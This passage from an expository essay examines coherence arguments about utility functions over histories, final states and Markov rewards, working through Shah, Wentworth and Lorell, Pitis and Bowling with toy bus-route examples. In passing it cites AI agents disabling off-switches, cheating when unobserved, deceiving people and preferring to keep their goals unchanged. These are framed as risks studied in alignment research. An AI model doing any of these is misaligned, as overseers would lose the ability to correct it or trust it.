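Testing the agent in new surroundings doesn't help either. If a direct train starts running from B to J and the traveller sees it, that observation becomes part of her history, and her policy already specifies what she does next. If she doesn't see it, she acts as before.

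More behaviour becomes evidence only if the observer distinguishes fewer outcomes. An observer who counts only the city as the outcome, and ignores the sight of a train, can find the traveller's choices inconsistent. But this restricts the outcome space, and Ngo has objected to the most common such restriction, which is to define utility over states. An observer could also write down a utility function before the tests and see whether it predicts the results. Unless he already knew the policy, he would need a function simple enough to guess.

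### How long the utility function is

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, builds on this idea. It accepts that every behaviour maximises something, and proposes calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximiser of expected utility. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" again and again. A program that models the whole world and picks whatever maximises a utility function giving 1 to the robot's actual behaviour is longer and predicts nothing extra, so the robot is not goal-directed by this definition.

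A complete list of an arbitrary policy needs one entry for each decision point. With two options at each step, n steps contain 2ⁿ − 1 decision points, so three steps need seven entries, twenty need 1,048,575, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build an agent that followed an arbitrary list of that length, so any agent that acts for long must have a policy with a much shorter description. Shah's utility function is then short as well, because it consists of the policy and a rule for awarding points.

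A utility function is interesting when it is much shorter than any other description of the behaviour. Suppose a settler in a network of 10,000 cities always takes the quickest route to J. A card listing her choice in each city would need 10,000 entries. Someone who already has the timetable and a route-finding program can replace the card with "get to J as soon as possible", and can also predict what she will do when the timetable changes. Shah's function can't be used to make such predictions, because one must already know whether the policy prescribes a new action to work out the function's value for that action.

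The test is not very informative in the original three-city network, because "always ride" and "one point per ride" are both about as short as a description can be. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The choice of language can change the result only by a fixed amount, but for an agent as simple as the settler with her three-line card, that amount could be larger than everything else in the description.

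Shah first answered that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted something, yet needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to a looser version of the proposal, in which a system is goal-directed for anyone who finds that description the most convenient. It is a weaker objection to the version based on the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Shah also answered that the proposal supports him, since he wanted people to argue from goal-directedness instead of from utility maximisation. He is right about that, since a short utility function is informative only because it is short, and no coherence theorem implies that an agent has one.

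Another commenter doubted that the test would be very useful. To find out whether a machine is best described as a maximiser, one has to work out how it behaves and compare that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do this can probably skip the comparison and check directly whether the machine will deceive people.

### Lotteries that share no history

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms also cover lotteries over histories, but Hibbard explains that independence doesn't rule out any behaviour there. Independence applies to lotteries that have some outcome in common. Every history records the actions in it, so two options that begin with different actions can't result in the same history.

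In Allais's urn example, many people prefer a bet that pays £1,200 on a green ball to one that pays £1,000 on a green or blue ball, but reverse their preference when both bets also pay £1,000 on red. If only the money counts, they violate independence. If outcomes are whole histories, winning £1,000 on red after choosing one bet is a different outcome from winning it after choosing the other, so the two bets no longer have the same outcome on red. A utility function that assigns 1 to every history containing the choices these people make, and 0 to all others, fits their choices exactly.

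Independence still restricts what an agent can say it prefers. Suppose the loop traveller says she prefers the loop to sitting in F, but also says she prefers a coin flip between sitting in F and making the settler's journey over a coin flip between the loop and the settler's journey. Both coin flips give the same chance of the settler's journey, so her statements violate independence.

An observer who wanted to confirm this through her actions might build a machine with two buttons, one for each lottery, that draws a journey from the lottery she picks and takes her on it. But pressing a button is an action, so it becomes part of her history. The settler's journey after pressing the left button is a different history from the same journey after pressing the right, so once again the lotteries have no histories in common.

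So the evidence against her is her answers, and answering is also an action. An observer who treats her answers as mere behaviour can construct a utility function that makes giving them optimal. They count against her only if they are sincere reports of her preferences, and the same must be true of Maurice's answer to Dreier's question.

### Stating a goal

Before Shah published his argument, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used nearly the same construction for a different purpose. They proposed to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and train an agent to maximise it, and they wanted to show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends, without disabling its off-switch, for instance, or cheating when nobody is watching. A function that rewards the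 agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H makes such behaviour optimal. (If chance plays a part, there must also be a policy that can stay within H whatever happens.)

As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that anyone can obtain the function. The learned model may be too small to represent it, there may be too little feedback to learn it from, and the trained agent may not come close enough to the optimum. But the function still states a goal that an agent can fail to meet, if the designer chooses H, the set of good histories, before seeing what the agent does. Shah instead defines H to match what the agent does, so the agent always meets the goal.

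Many goals concern how something happens, and a utility function over histories can express them. A utility function over final states cannot penalize a lie told along the way unless the final state contains some record of it. Hibbard uses histories to express rules of conduct, giving each history a utility based on how many rules the agent breaks in it and how serious they are. The agent can then compare its options even when every one of them breaks some rule. If trespassing lowers utility by 1 and letting a child walk into traffic lowers it by 100, the agent should run across a private garden to stop the child.

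*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express every goal either. For example, suppose a tour guide on the bus line has six steps and should spend three riding once round from F, then three resting in F. Rewards based only on the city and the action can't make this the only best plan. To beat resting for all six steps, the trip would have to be worth more than three steps of rest, but to beat going round twice, it would have to be worth less. A utility function over histories can give this plan the highest number.

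## Utility over final states

If utility depends only on the final state, Shah's method of awarding points for prescribed actions works only when that state records those actions. John Wentworth argued in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) that coherence becomes a demanding condition when utility depends only on something far in the agent's future.

### Working backwards from the last step

Without rewards along the way or discounting, the Bellman equation reduces to

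V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1),

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step. At the last moment T, V(s, T) is the utility u(s).

Suppose a traveller on the bus line has three steps, and that ending in J has a utility of 2 for her, ending in F has a utility of 1 and ending in B has a utility of 0. We start with those numbers and fill in each row from the one above:

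| Steps left | F | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With one step left, B is worth only 1 because its bus goes to F.

The settler rides when she is in F or B and stays when she is in J. She never moves to a city when she could have had one with a higher value, so her policy is optimal for this utility function. She ends in J from every starting point except B with one step left, where she chooses F over B.

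The traveller's goal appears only in the top row. A different goal would change the numbers, but each entry below the top row would still be the larger of two entries in the row above. Wentworth therefore treats these conditions as properties of the environment. An observer who knows the bus routes can check the table without knowing what the traveller wants.

### A corrupted cache

A *cache* is a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recalculating them. Wentworth's first example is a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If three neighbouring entries in the cache are 3, 5 and 11, at least one of them is wrong.

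His second example is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number counts. Each turn, the player chooses one of four operations, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. From 23, these lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. However the game scores the final number, the value of holding 23 on one turn must therefore equal the value of holding whichever of those four numbers is most valuable on the next turn.

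Suppose someone changes the traveller's table entry for B with one step left from 1 to 5. The entry for J with two steps left should then be 5, the larger of 2 and 5, but it is still 2. The error can also leave her worse off. In J with two steps left, she rides to B because she expects 5. From there she can do no better than F, so she ends with a utility of 1 when she could have had 2.

Wentworth thinks something similar happens to people. Someone who often hears that spreading a certain idea is important may come to value spreading it, even if doing so serves none of her other goals.

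*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) describes a related fault in systems that learn from records of past behaviour and then choose the actions that went with success. Such a system picks an action as if its later choices would follow the old behaviour, though they will not. The paper's example is a mountain race with a slow trail through the forest and a fast one over a ridge. Suppose that past runners split evenly between the trails. Half of those in the forest won, but only a tenth of those on the ridge did, because the rest took a wrong turning at the top. Only one winner in six took the ridge, so a system that imitates winners takes it one time in six. Yet if it always took the ridge, it would win every time, because it would take the correct turning at the top, as every winner there did.

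A system whose values violate the equations can still make optimal choices for some utility function over final states, so *Coherence of Caches and Agents* goes too far when it concludes that such a system maximises no such function. The violation shows only that the stored numbers are not the true values for any such function. If we multiplied every entry in the row for one step left by ten, the equations for the row below would fail, but the traveller would make the same choices because the order of the cities within the row would be the same. We have to examine her policy to find out whether her behaviour is coherent.

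### Ties

Given only a policy, we can ask whether any table of values satisfies the equations and fits the policy's choices. Wentworth considers two definitions of "fits", which both require the agent to move to a state with the highest value among those it could reach. The strict definition also requires it to choose at random when several states tie, while the lenient one lets it break ties in any way.

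The loop traveller fails both definitions. With one step left, she goes from F to J, from J to B and from B to F. The strict definition requires u(J) > u(F), u(B) > u(J) and u(F) > u(B), which is impossible. The lenient definition replaces each ">" with "≥", so it requires u(F) = u(J) = u(B). This utility function is trivial because it fits every policy.

The settler also fails the strict definition. When she is in F with two steps left, she can take the bus now or wait one step first, and she ends in J either way. Because the two options tie, the strict definition requires her to choose between them at random, but she always takes the bus immediately. It makes little sense to call her incoherent for this, since she always reaches the best city available. It is better to use the lenient definition and exclude constant utility functions separately, as the definition of coherence does.

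Of the eight policies that depend only on the current city, six are optimal for some non-constant utility function over final cities. In three of these, the traveller stays in one city and rides from the other two, as the settler does. In the other three, she stays in two cities and rides from the third. For example, riding only from F is optimal for a traveller who is equally happy to end in J or B and less happy to end in F.

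Always riding and never riding are the two policies that fail. Someone who never rides stays in F when she could have gone to J, in J when she could have gone to B, and in B when she could have gone to F, so her three utilities must be equal too.

She wastes nothing by staying put. She might have preferential gaps, leaving all three cities unranked and moving only to a city she prefers. She would then follow no dominated plan but still fail the test. An agent can therefore fail to be coherent over final states without losing out by her own standards.

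### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider an agent that always knows the current state. The state and action determine the next state, and only the final state has utility. The agent's policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a policy is optimal for no utility function except a constant one if and only if its revealed preferences are inconsistent "transitively between all final states".

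A simple example is a world where every state can be reached from every other in one step, and the agent's policy is to always stay put. If this policy maximizes utility, the state the agent stays in must be at least as good as all the others, since it could have moved to any of them. This is true of every state, so they all have the same utility.

In the general proof, the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states. It moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second that V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values are equal. Let X be the final state the policy reaches from A, and Y the one it reaches from B. An optimal policy reaches the best final state available, so V(A, t) = u(X) and V(B, t) = u(Y). Therefore, u(X) = u(Y).

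If one reversal forces u(X) = u(Y) and another forces u(Y) = u(Z), then all three utilities are equal. If such equalities connect all final states, the utility function must be constant.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the equalities do not connect all the final states. They group together the final states that are forced to be equal, order the groups by revealed preference, and use each group's position as its utility. For the settler, each city forms its own group, and the order from lowest to highest is B, F, J, which gives the utilities 0, 1 and 2 in the table above.

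### Why reversals are not enough

The converse holds only if the groups can be put in order, which can fail, as with the loop traveller. Suppose she has one step. The choice between F and J arises only in F, the choice between J and B only in J, and the choice between B and F only in B. She never faces the same pair of cities twice, so she never reverses a preference. Each city is then its own group, but she chooses J over F, B over J and F over B, so no assignment of utilities to the cities fits her choices.

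If inconsistency means only that the agent reverses its choice between two options, the theorem is therefore false. Wentworth and Lorell's proof says in passing that any cycle among the groups would count as another inconsistency. This is the right repair, but it has to be part of the definition, and it has to cover cycles of any length. (With two steps left, all three cities are reachable from everywhere and reversals do appear. She ends in B instead of F when she starts from F, and in F instead of B when she starts from J.)

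A version of the theorem with cycles built in has a shorter proof. A policy *picks* X over Y if, from some state at some moment, it ends in X although it could have ended in Y. A policy is optimal for u exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every such pick. In this version, the policy is optimal for constant utility functions alone if and only if a chain of picks leads from each final state to every other.

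If there are such chains from every final state to every other, then u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(X) for any two final states X and Y, so u is constant. If there is no chain from some X to some Y, we give utility 0 to X and to every final state that a chain from X leads to, and utility 1 to the rest, including Y. The policy never ends in a state with utility 0 when it could have ended in one with utility 1. If it did, a chain from X would lead to the second state, which would then have utility 0 as well. The policy is therefore optimal for a utility function that isn't constant.

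Economists who test whether shoppers maximise utility also follow chains of any length. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes applying their methods to language models and sets out the main condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A purchase directly reveals a preference for what the shopper bought over everything else she could have afforded, and a chain of such purchases reveals a preference indirectly. If she has revealed, directly or indirectly, that she prefers basket X to basket Y, she must never buy Y when X would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that her purchases satisfy this condition if and only if they maximise some utility function that increases with the amount of each good.

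That theorem excludes constant utility functions by assuming that the shopper always wants more of something. A shopper who passes up a cheaper bundle must then strictly prefer the one she bought, because she could have spent the leftover money on something else she wanted. A cycle of purchases that includes such a choice is a contradiction. The traveller's choices don't involve money, so her cycle only shows that the cities are tied.

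Requiring that utility not be constant still allows trivial utility functions. Suppose the map includes an island that no bus serves. A utility function that gives 1 to the island and 0 to the three cities isn't constant, but the loop traveller maximises it whatever she does, because she can never get to the island or leave it. To be informative, a utility function must assign different values to at least some places that she can choose between.

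### Policies that are nearly optimal

The theorem is about optimal policies, but Wentworth and Lorell say the argument still works for real agents, which make mistakes, if we allow a margin. Let ε be the largest amount by which the policy ever falls short of the best available utility. If the policy picks X over Y, then u(X) ≥ u(Y) − ε.

With three steps to go, the loop traveller always ends in the city where she started, although she could have reached any of the three. No city can therefore be better than another by more than ε. If we could observe only her choices with one step left, the three cities could differ in utility by up to 2ε, because each comparison in a chain adds another ε. In a ring of ten cities, the difference could be up to 9ε.

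A graded measure of coherence has to fix the scale of the utilities before it can compare two agents, because the size of ε depends on that scale. Dividing all the utilities by 1,000 makes any policy nearly optimal. If the best city has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the loop traveller's shortfall is as large as possible, because when she starts in the worst city, she returns to it after three steps when she could have ended in the best.

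### How rewards along the way remove the constraint

If the agent can also receive a reward at each step, every table of values passes. Wentworth showed this in reply to a reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. For each state and each moment before the last, let the reward be

r(s, t) = V(s, t) − max V(s′, t + 1).

(His comment has the sign reversed.) The reward is whatever must be added to make the equation true, so the equation always holds.

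In the corrupted table, someone had raised the entry for B with one step left from 1 to 5. For this table, the formula gives a reward of 4 for being in B with one step left, −3 for being in either J or B with two steps left, and 0 otherwise. From J with two steps left, riding to B and then to F now yields −3 + 4 + 1 = 2, while staying in J yields −3 + 0 + 2 = −1. The detour through B used to be worse than staying in J, but it is now the best plan because the formula has made the table's error part of the goal.

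If rewards can depend on actions, any policy is optimal for some reward function. Wentworth and Lorell note that one can reward whatever the policy does by enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

They compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field. In a vacuum, where there are no charges, the field must obey strict equations, and measurements can reveal violations. Likewise, coherence constrains an agent's choices only during stretches when it receives no reward. When a commenter asked whether utility could also attach to a state at an intermediate time, Wentworth answered that it could, and that a few such times cause no problem as long as enough "empty space" remains between them.

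### Worlds where paths never merge

The theorem rules out some behavior because different paths can lead to the same state. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* illustrated this with a building that has a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. Someone who goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door must value the rooms equally, since she can reach both rooms from either door. But if the state also records which door she used, each room becomes two final states. She can then prefer room A when she enters by the front door and room B when she enters by the side door, without contradiction.

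Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the theorem rules out nothing if paths never merge. The diagram of states and moves is then a tree, or a forest if there are several starting points, and exactly one path leads to each final state. A final state therefore identifies a whole history, so the penalties that make any deterministic policy optimal over histories also work for final states. Wentworth agreed that Byrnes was technically correct.

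The bus line becomes a tree if the driver gives each traveller a card and stamps it at every step with the name of the city and what she did. A card that only counts rides records much less, and many paths still merge, but it is enough to make the loop traveller optimal for a utility function equal to the number of rides.

Money can serve the same purpose as the card. If each ride is a taxi that costs $50, the traveller who goes round once ends in F with $150 less, which is a different final state from being in F with all her money. Her behaviour is optimal for someone who wants to end up with as little money as possible. The test therefore detects incoherence when the rides are free and leave no trace, but when she pays for them, the observer must also assume that she doesn't want to be poor.

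A language model that writes text piece by piece is in a similar position if its state is all the text so far. Once two texts diverge, adding to the end can't make them the same, so any deterministic rule for writing passes. A meaningful test has to leave something out of the final state, for example by counting only the answer and not the working that led to it.

Byrnes considers whether the physical world is like this. The laws of physics don't erase information, so in principle the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050 record whether someone used her little finger in 2025. A preference for never using it is then equivalent to an extremely complicated preference about air molecules. Byrnes dismisses this as an irrelevant technicality, because nobody could measure the difference. At any level of detail that people or machines can observe, many paths lead to the same state.

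Byrnes adds a case where the record is easy to read: an agent cares about what a ledger of past events will contain on 1 January 2050. If the ledger can be altered, the agent can do what it likes for 25 years and then change the entries. But if the ledger is tamper-proof, its final contents reflect what the agent did. Byrnes thinks we should then describe the agent as having preferences about histories, with the ledger as the mechanism that implements them. That seems right, and it means that whether a utility function is "over final states" depends on what the final state contains as well as how we describe it.

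### Hidden information

The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state. Suppose the gold is in prize room A. A sign at the front door correctly points to A, but a sign at the side door points to room B. A visitor who wants the gold and trusts the signs goes to A from the front and to B from the side. The argument above implies that the two rooms have the same utility for her, which is false because she picked B only because she was misinformed.

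Wentworth and Lorell concede that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof". An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't look up that state's value, so it has to choose based on its beliefs. An observer would then have to infer both its beliefs and its utilities from its behaviour. The agent may also have reasons, absent in the simple setting, to do things like leave itself a note. The policies in the theorem have no memory apart from the state, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest representing an agent that learns by letting its choices depend on all earlier states.

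Random outcomes are easier to handle than uncertainty about the current state. If the traveller knows which city she is in and how often each bus breaks down, the value of an action is the average value of the cities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For a given policy, each decision gives a linear inequality that the final utilities must satisfy, and a computer can check whether any non-constant utilities satisfy them all. The inequalities now depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, because the traveller may have to choose between a likely second-best city and an unlikely favourite.

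### Is the utility function assumed from the start?

A critic in the comments accepted the proof but thought it assumed what it was meant to show. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern, Wentworth and Lorell start with utilities over final states and ask which policies could maximise them. The critic suspected that they avoided money-pump arguments only by skipping the step that needs them. The critic also asked why a very capable AI system should belong to the restricted class of agents that care about outcomes of this kind, since anything maximises some utility function.

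Wentworth replied that he used to answer this by saying that designers will train systems to use resources efficiently, because they care about those resources and can measure them. He still thinks that answer is correct, but now prefers another. Most systems can be described as maximising something, but their utility functions usually concern only what is close to them in space and time, and they do little to shape the rest of the world. A system that makes and carries out long-term plans has large effects on distant things, so he argues that it must behave at least approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over them.

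The critic doubted that distance restricts much, because one can take any system, look at its distant effects, and describe the world so that the system was optimising for them. This works for the loop traveller if we describe the final states more finely, as the card and the taxi fares show, but not if we only relabel F, J and B, since no three unequal numbers fit her choices. Wentworth is right that the theorem needs no list of valuable resources, but it does need a list of final states that leaves out most of the past.

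Even with such a list, long-range planning doesn't guarantee that an agent will pass. Suppose a courier receives a slip each morning with the name of a city on it, travels there by the quickest route, and throws the slip away on arrival. She plans well and reliably controls where she ends up. But from the same starting city, she ends some days in F, some in J and some in B, though she could have reached any of the three each time. If the final state is the city alone, only a constant utility function fits her policy. Whether she has met her goal of ending in the city named on the slip depends on her whole history, because the slip is gone by evening.

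Wentworth could answer that on any one day she maximises a utility function over final cities, and the slip determines which function. That is true, and it may be all we need to predict what she will do that day. But an observer can detect incoherence only by comparing choices made in different situations, which requires assuming that the agent has the same goal in all of them. In a world without chance, a single journey can't show incoherence, because the traveller may have wanted to go wherever she ended up.

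## Utility added up over the states passed through

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Its researchers usually attach a reward to each step and define the utility of a history as a discounted sum:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. Whether the loop traveller is coherent by this standard depends on whether the reward may vary with her action as well as her state.

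### Rewards for actions and rewards for cities

When a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, Shah's points for prescribed actions can be assigned without a record of the past, so they are a Markov reward that makes the policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a version that gives 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other.

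A reward that depends only on the city is much more restrictive. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the values of riding forever from each city:

V(F) = r(F) + γV(J)
V(J) = r(J) + γV(B)
V(B) = r(B) + γV(F)

If she waited one step in F and then rode forever, she would get r(F) + γV(F). Riding at once must be at least as good, so V(J) ≥ V(F). By the same argument in the other two cities, V(B) ≥ V(J) and V(F) ≥ V(B). All three values therefore equal some number v. The first equation becomes v = r(F) + γv, so r(F) = (1 − γ)v, and the other two equations give the same reward for J and B. The reward is constant, so every policy is optimal for it, and the loop traveller is not coherent.

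*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* assumes an endless journey without discounting, so these sums may be infinite. Comparing average rewards per step gives the same result. Travelling around the loop earns the average of the three cities' rewards, which is less than staying in the best city would earn unless all three rewards are equal.

A traveller who never rides fails too, because the same inequalities hold in reverse. The other six policies that depend only on the city are each optimal for some non-constant reward, so the test gives the same results for these policies as a utility function over final cities. Because the reward depends only on cities, the test also assumes that the loop traveller doesn't care about the rides themselves, but they may keep riding simply because they enjoy it.

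### How little a policy reveals about its reward

The settler, who rides from F and B and stays in J, passes the test, but we still don't know what she wants. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward in J is 1. Then J is worth 10, F is worth r(F) + 9, and B is worth r(B) + 0.9r(F) + 8.1. Her policy is optimal whenever J is worth at least as much as F, and F at least as much as B. This simplifies to

r(F) ≤ 1 and r(B) ≤ 0.9 + 0.1r(F).

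If the reward in F is 0, the reward in B can be anything up to 0.9. She takes the same buses whether she likes B nearly as much as J or finds it unbearable.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts their result with a case where an observer knows the agent's utilities for all its plans. In that case, for any chosen discount factor γ, exactly one reward reproduces the value of the best plan and of each first step away from it. But a different γ gives a different reward, and behaviour doesn't show which γ to choose.

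Knowing how the settler ranks every endless journey from F would still not show whether she enjoys being in J or arriving there. Suppose one scheme gives a reward of 1 for each step she spends in J, and another gives 4.5 for riding into J, 0.5 for each step she stays there and −4 for leaving. With γ = 0.9, her own journey from F totals 9 under both. Each of the other endless journeys from F also has the same total under both schemes, so both rank the journeys identically. This is because the second scheme adds 0.9φ(next city) − φ(current city) to each step's reward, where φ is 5 for J and 0 elsewhere. Once discounted and summed along a journey, these additions cancel except for the φ of the starting city, which is 0 for F.

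The two schemes can give different totals for journeys that end. If she rides from F to J and the journey ends there, she gets 0 under the first scheme and 4.5 under the second. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider lotteries over journeys of every finite length, including the empty journey, which is why the rewards they derive are unique except for scale.

### Axioms for a sum of rewards

The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. If a goal is a policy that depends only on the current state, the hypothesis is true, because a reward can be given for the actions the policy prescribes. The hypothesis is a stronger claim if a goal is a ranking of all lotteries over journeys.

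The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms alone give each journey its own number, with no connection between the number for a journey and the numbers for its parts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom at a time:

| Added axiom | Utility of a move followed by the rest of the journey |
|---|---|
| none | any number |
| memorylessness | r + m × (utility of the rest) |
| additivity | r + (utility of the rest) |
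| path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

*Memorylessness* means that the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. The proof uses the fact that a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. A traveller who has just ridden from F to J ranks her futures from J as she would if she had started there. Her utilities for those futures therefore represent the same preferences with or without the ride included, so the two sets of utilities can differ only by a positive factor m and a constant r, both of which depend on the move.

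A traveller who likes to take the coast road one way and the mountain road the other, in either order, violates memorylessness, because her ranking of the two roads home depends on which one she took out. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) find a similar failure in an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where an agent should take different actions in two states but may choose which action to take in each state.

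*Additivity* removes the factor m. It implies that if a traveller faces a coin toss between two futures and must take an extra ride before one of them, she doesn't mind which. Discounting breaks this indifference. Suppose the futures are worth 10 and 2, and the ride is worth nothing but reduces the value of whatever follows by a tenth. Putting the ride before the better future gives an average of (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, while putting it before the worse one gives (10 + 1.8)/2 = 5.9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can still include an ordinary discount factor by treating it as a chance that the journey ends at each step.

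Under *path-obliviousness*, only the first and last states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics. If the starting state is fixed, utility depends only on the final state.

Pitis starts from rankings of policies, each paired with a starting state, because people may judge a journey partly by risks that never materialised. The axiom that does most of the work in his theory is *dynamic consistency*: the agent's ranking of plans for after its next action must be the same before and after it acts. The result is a Bellman equation in which the discount can vary with the state and action:

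U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of Π from the next state).

The number Γ can even exceed 1, provided that the far future eventually counts for less and less. On the bus line, the ride from F could multiply the value of what follows by 1.2 if the other two rides multiplied it by 0.8 each, because a full circuit would then multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.768. A passenger cannot board in F again without completing the circuit. This answers some economists' argument that no factor could exceed 1 because an agent could otherwise repeat the same step forever and gain without limit.

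To show that a fixed discount is too narrow, Pitis imagines an agent walking forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. He assigns several routes utilities that satisfy all his axioms, and proves that no Markov reward with a fixed discount fits them. With a discount of γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best plans give two other routes utilities of −30 and −20, which puts those two in the wrong order. This error wouldn't affect an agent that always finds the best plan, but an agent that has to settle for one of those two routes could choose the worse one.

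Bowling and colleagues combine these ideas in a single axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two futures and t a step that could come before either. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

If γ = 0.9 and the futures are worth 10 and 2, both lotteries have an expected utility of 10.8/1.9, or about 5.7, because the uneven probabilities compensate exactly for the discount. An agent's preferences satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if and only if they can be described by a Markov reward and a discount that lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. Fixing γ at 1 makes the axiom equivalent to additivity, and allowing γ to be any non-negative number makes it equivalent to memorylessness.

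Without the new axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole past. The reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues call this construction trivial and point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward.

### Risk and hard limits

Some goals violate the older axioms as well. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether its second reward is 0 or 1. It scores each policy by the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, for a score of 1. The second policy is better but requires the agent to remember the first reward.

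Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of their new axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state. This makes the policy optimal for a Markov reward, but the agent's whole ranking still doesn't fit one, because it also violates independence, and adding more memory to the state can't fix that. The agent prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1, yet prefers a certain 1 to a coin toss between 1 and 2.

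Bowling and colleagues show that hard limits on averages can cause the same problem. Suppose a courier company wants to make as many deliveries as possible but must use at most 10 litres of fuel a day on average. It prefers a plan with 5 deliveries and 10 litres to one with 8 deliveries and 12 litres, because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company carries out its chosen plan or has a quiet day with no deliveries and 6 litres. The first plan now averages 2.5 deliveries and 8 litres, and the second averages 4 deliveries and 9 litres. Both are within the limit, so adding the same chance of a quiet day to each plan reverses the company's preference.

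### Work, play and two discount rates

Two goals that each fit a Markov reward may have a sum that doesn't. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these totals:

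| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But if it makes the same calculation every day, it will play every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

No Markov reward makes "play once, then work" the best plan. The situation is the same every day, so a Markov reward assigns one number to play and one to work. If the numbers differ, the agent should always choose the activity with the higher number, and if they are equal, every plan is equally good.

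Pitis proves a general version. He assumes that each goal and their combination satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that options equally good by every goal are equally good by the combination. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities. Suppose the weights are equal, and two plans for tomorrow differ by x in the value of play and by y in the value of work. With discount factors of 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, the difference seen from today is 0.5x + 0.9y. No single discount factor γ can describe the combination, because γ(x + y) would have to equal this difference for all x and y, which requires γ = 0.5 when y is 0 and γ = 0.9 when x is 0.

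The contradiction disappears if the weights change with time. Each day, the agent multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays. On the second day, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so it works, and work stays ahead on every later day. The agent has to keep track of one extra number for each goal, though in this example a count of the days would be enough.

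Pitis expects the problem to arise for AI systems that serve several people, such as a household robot whose two owners are not equally patient. Giving everyone the same discount rate would avoid it, but would override at least one owner's preferences about waiting.

### Ngo's objections to coherence over states

Ngo raised three objections to using coherence over momentary states to predict what agents do.

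One objection is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. People sometimes decide to want different things, and blackmail or brain damage can change what they want. Ngo doesn't think this objection matters much for very capable AI systems, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it loses if its wants change.

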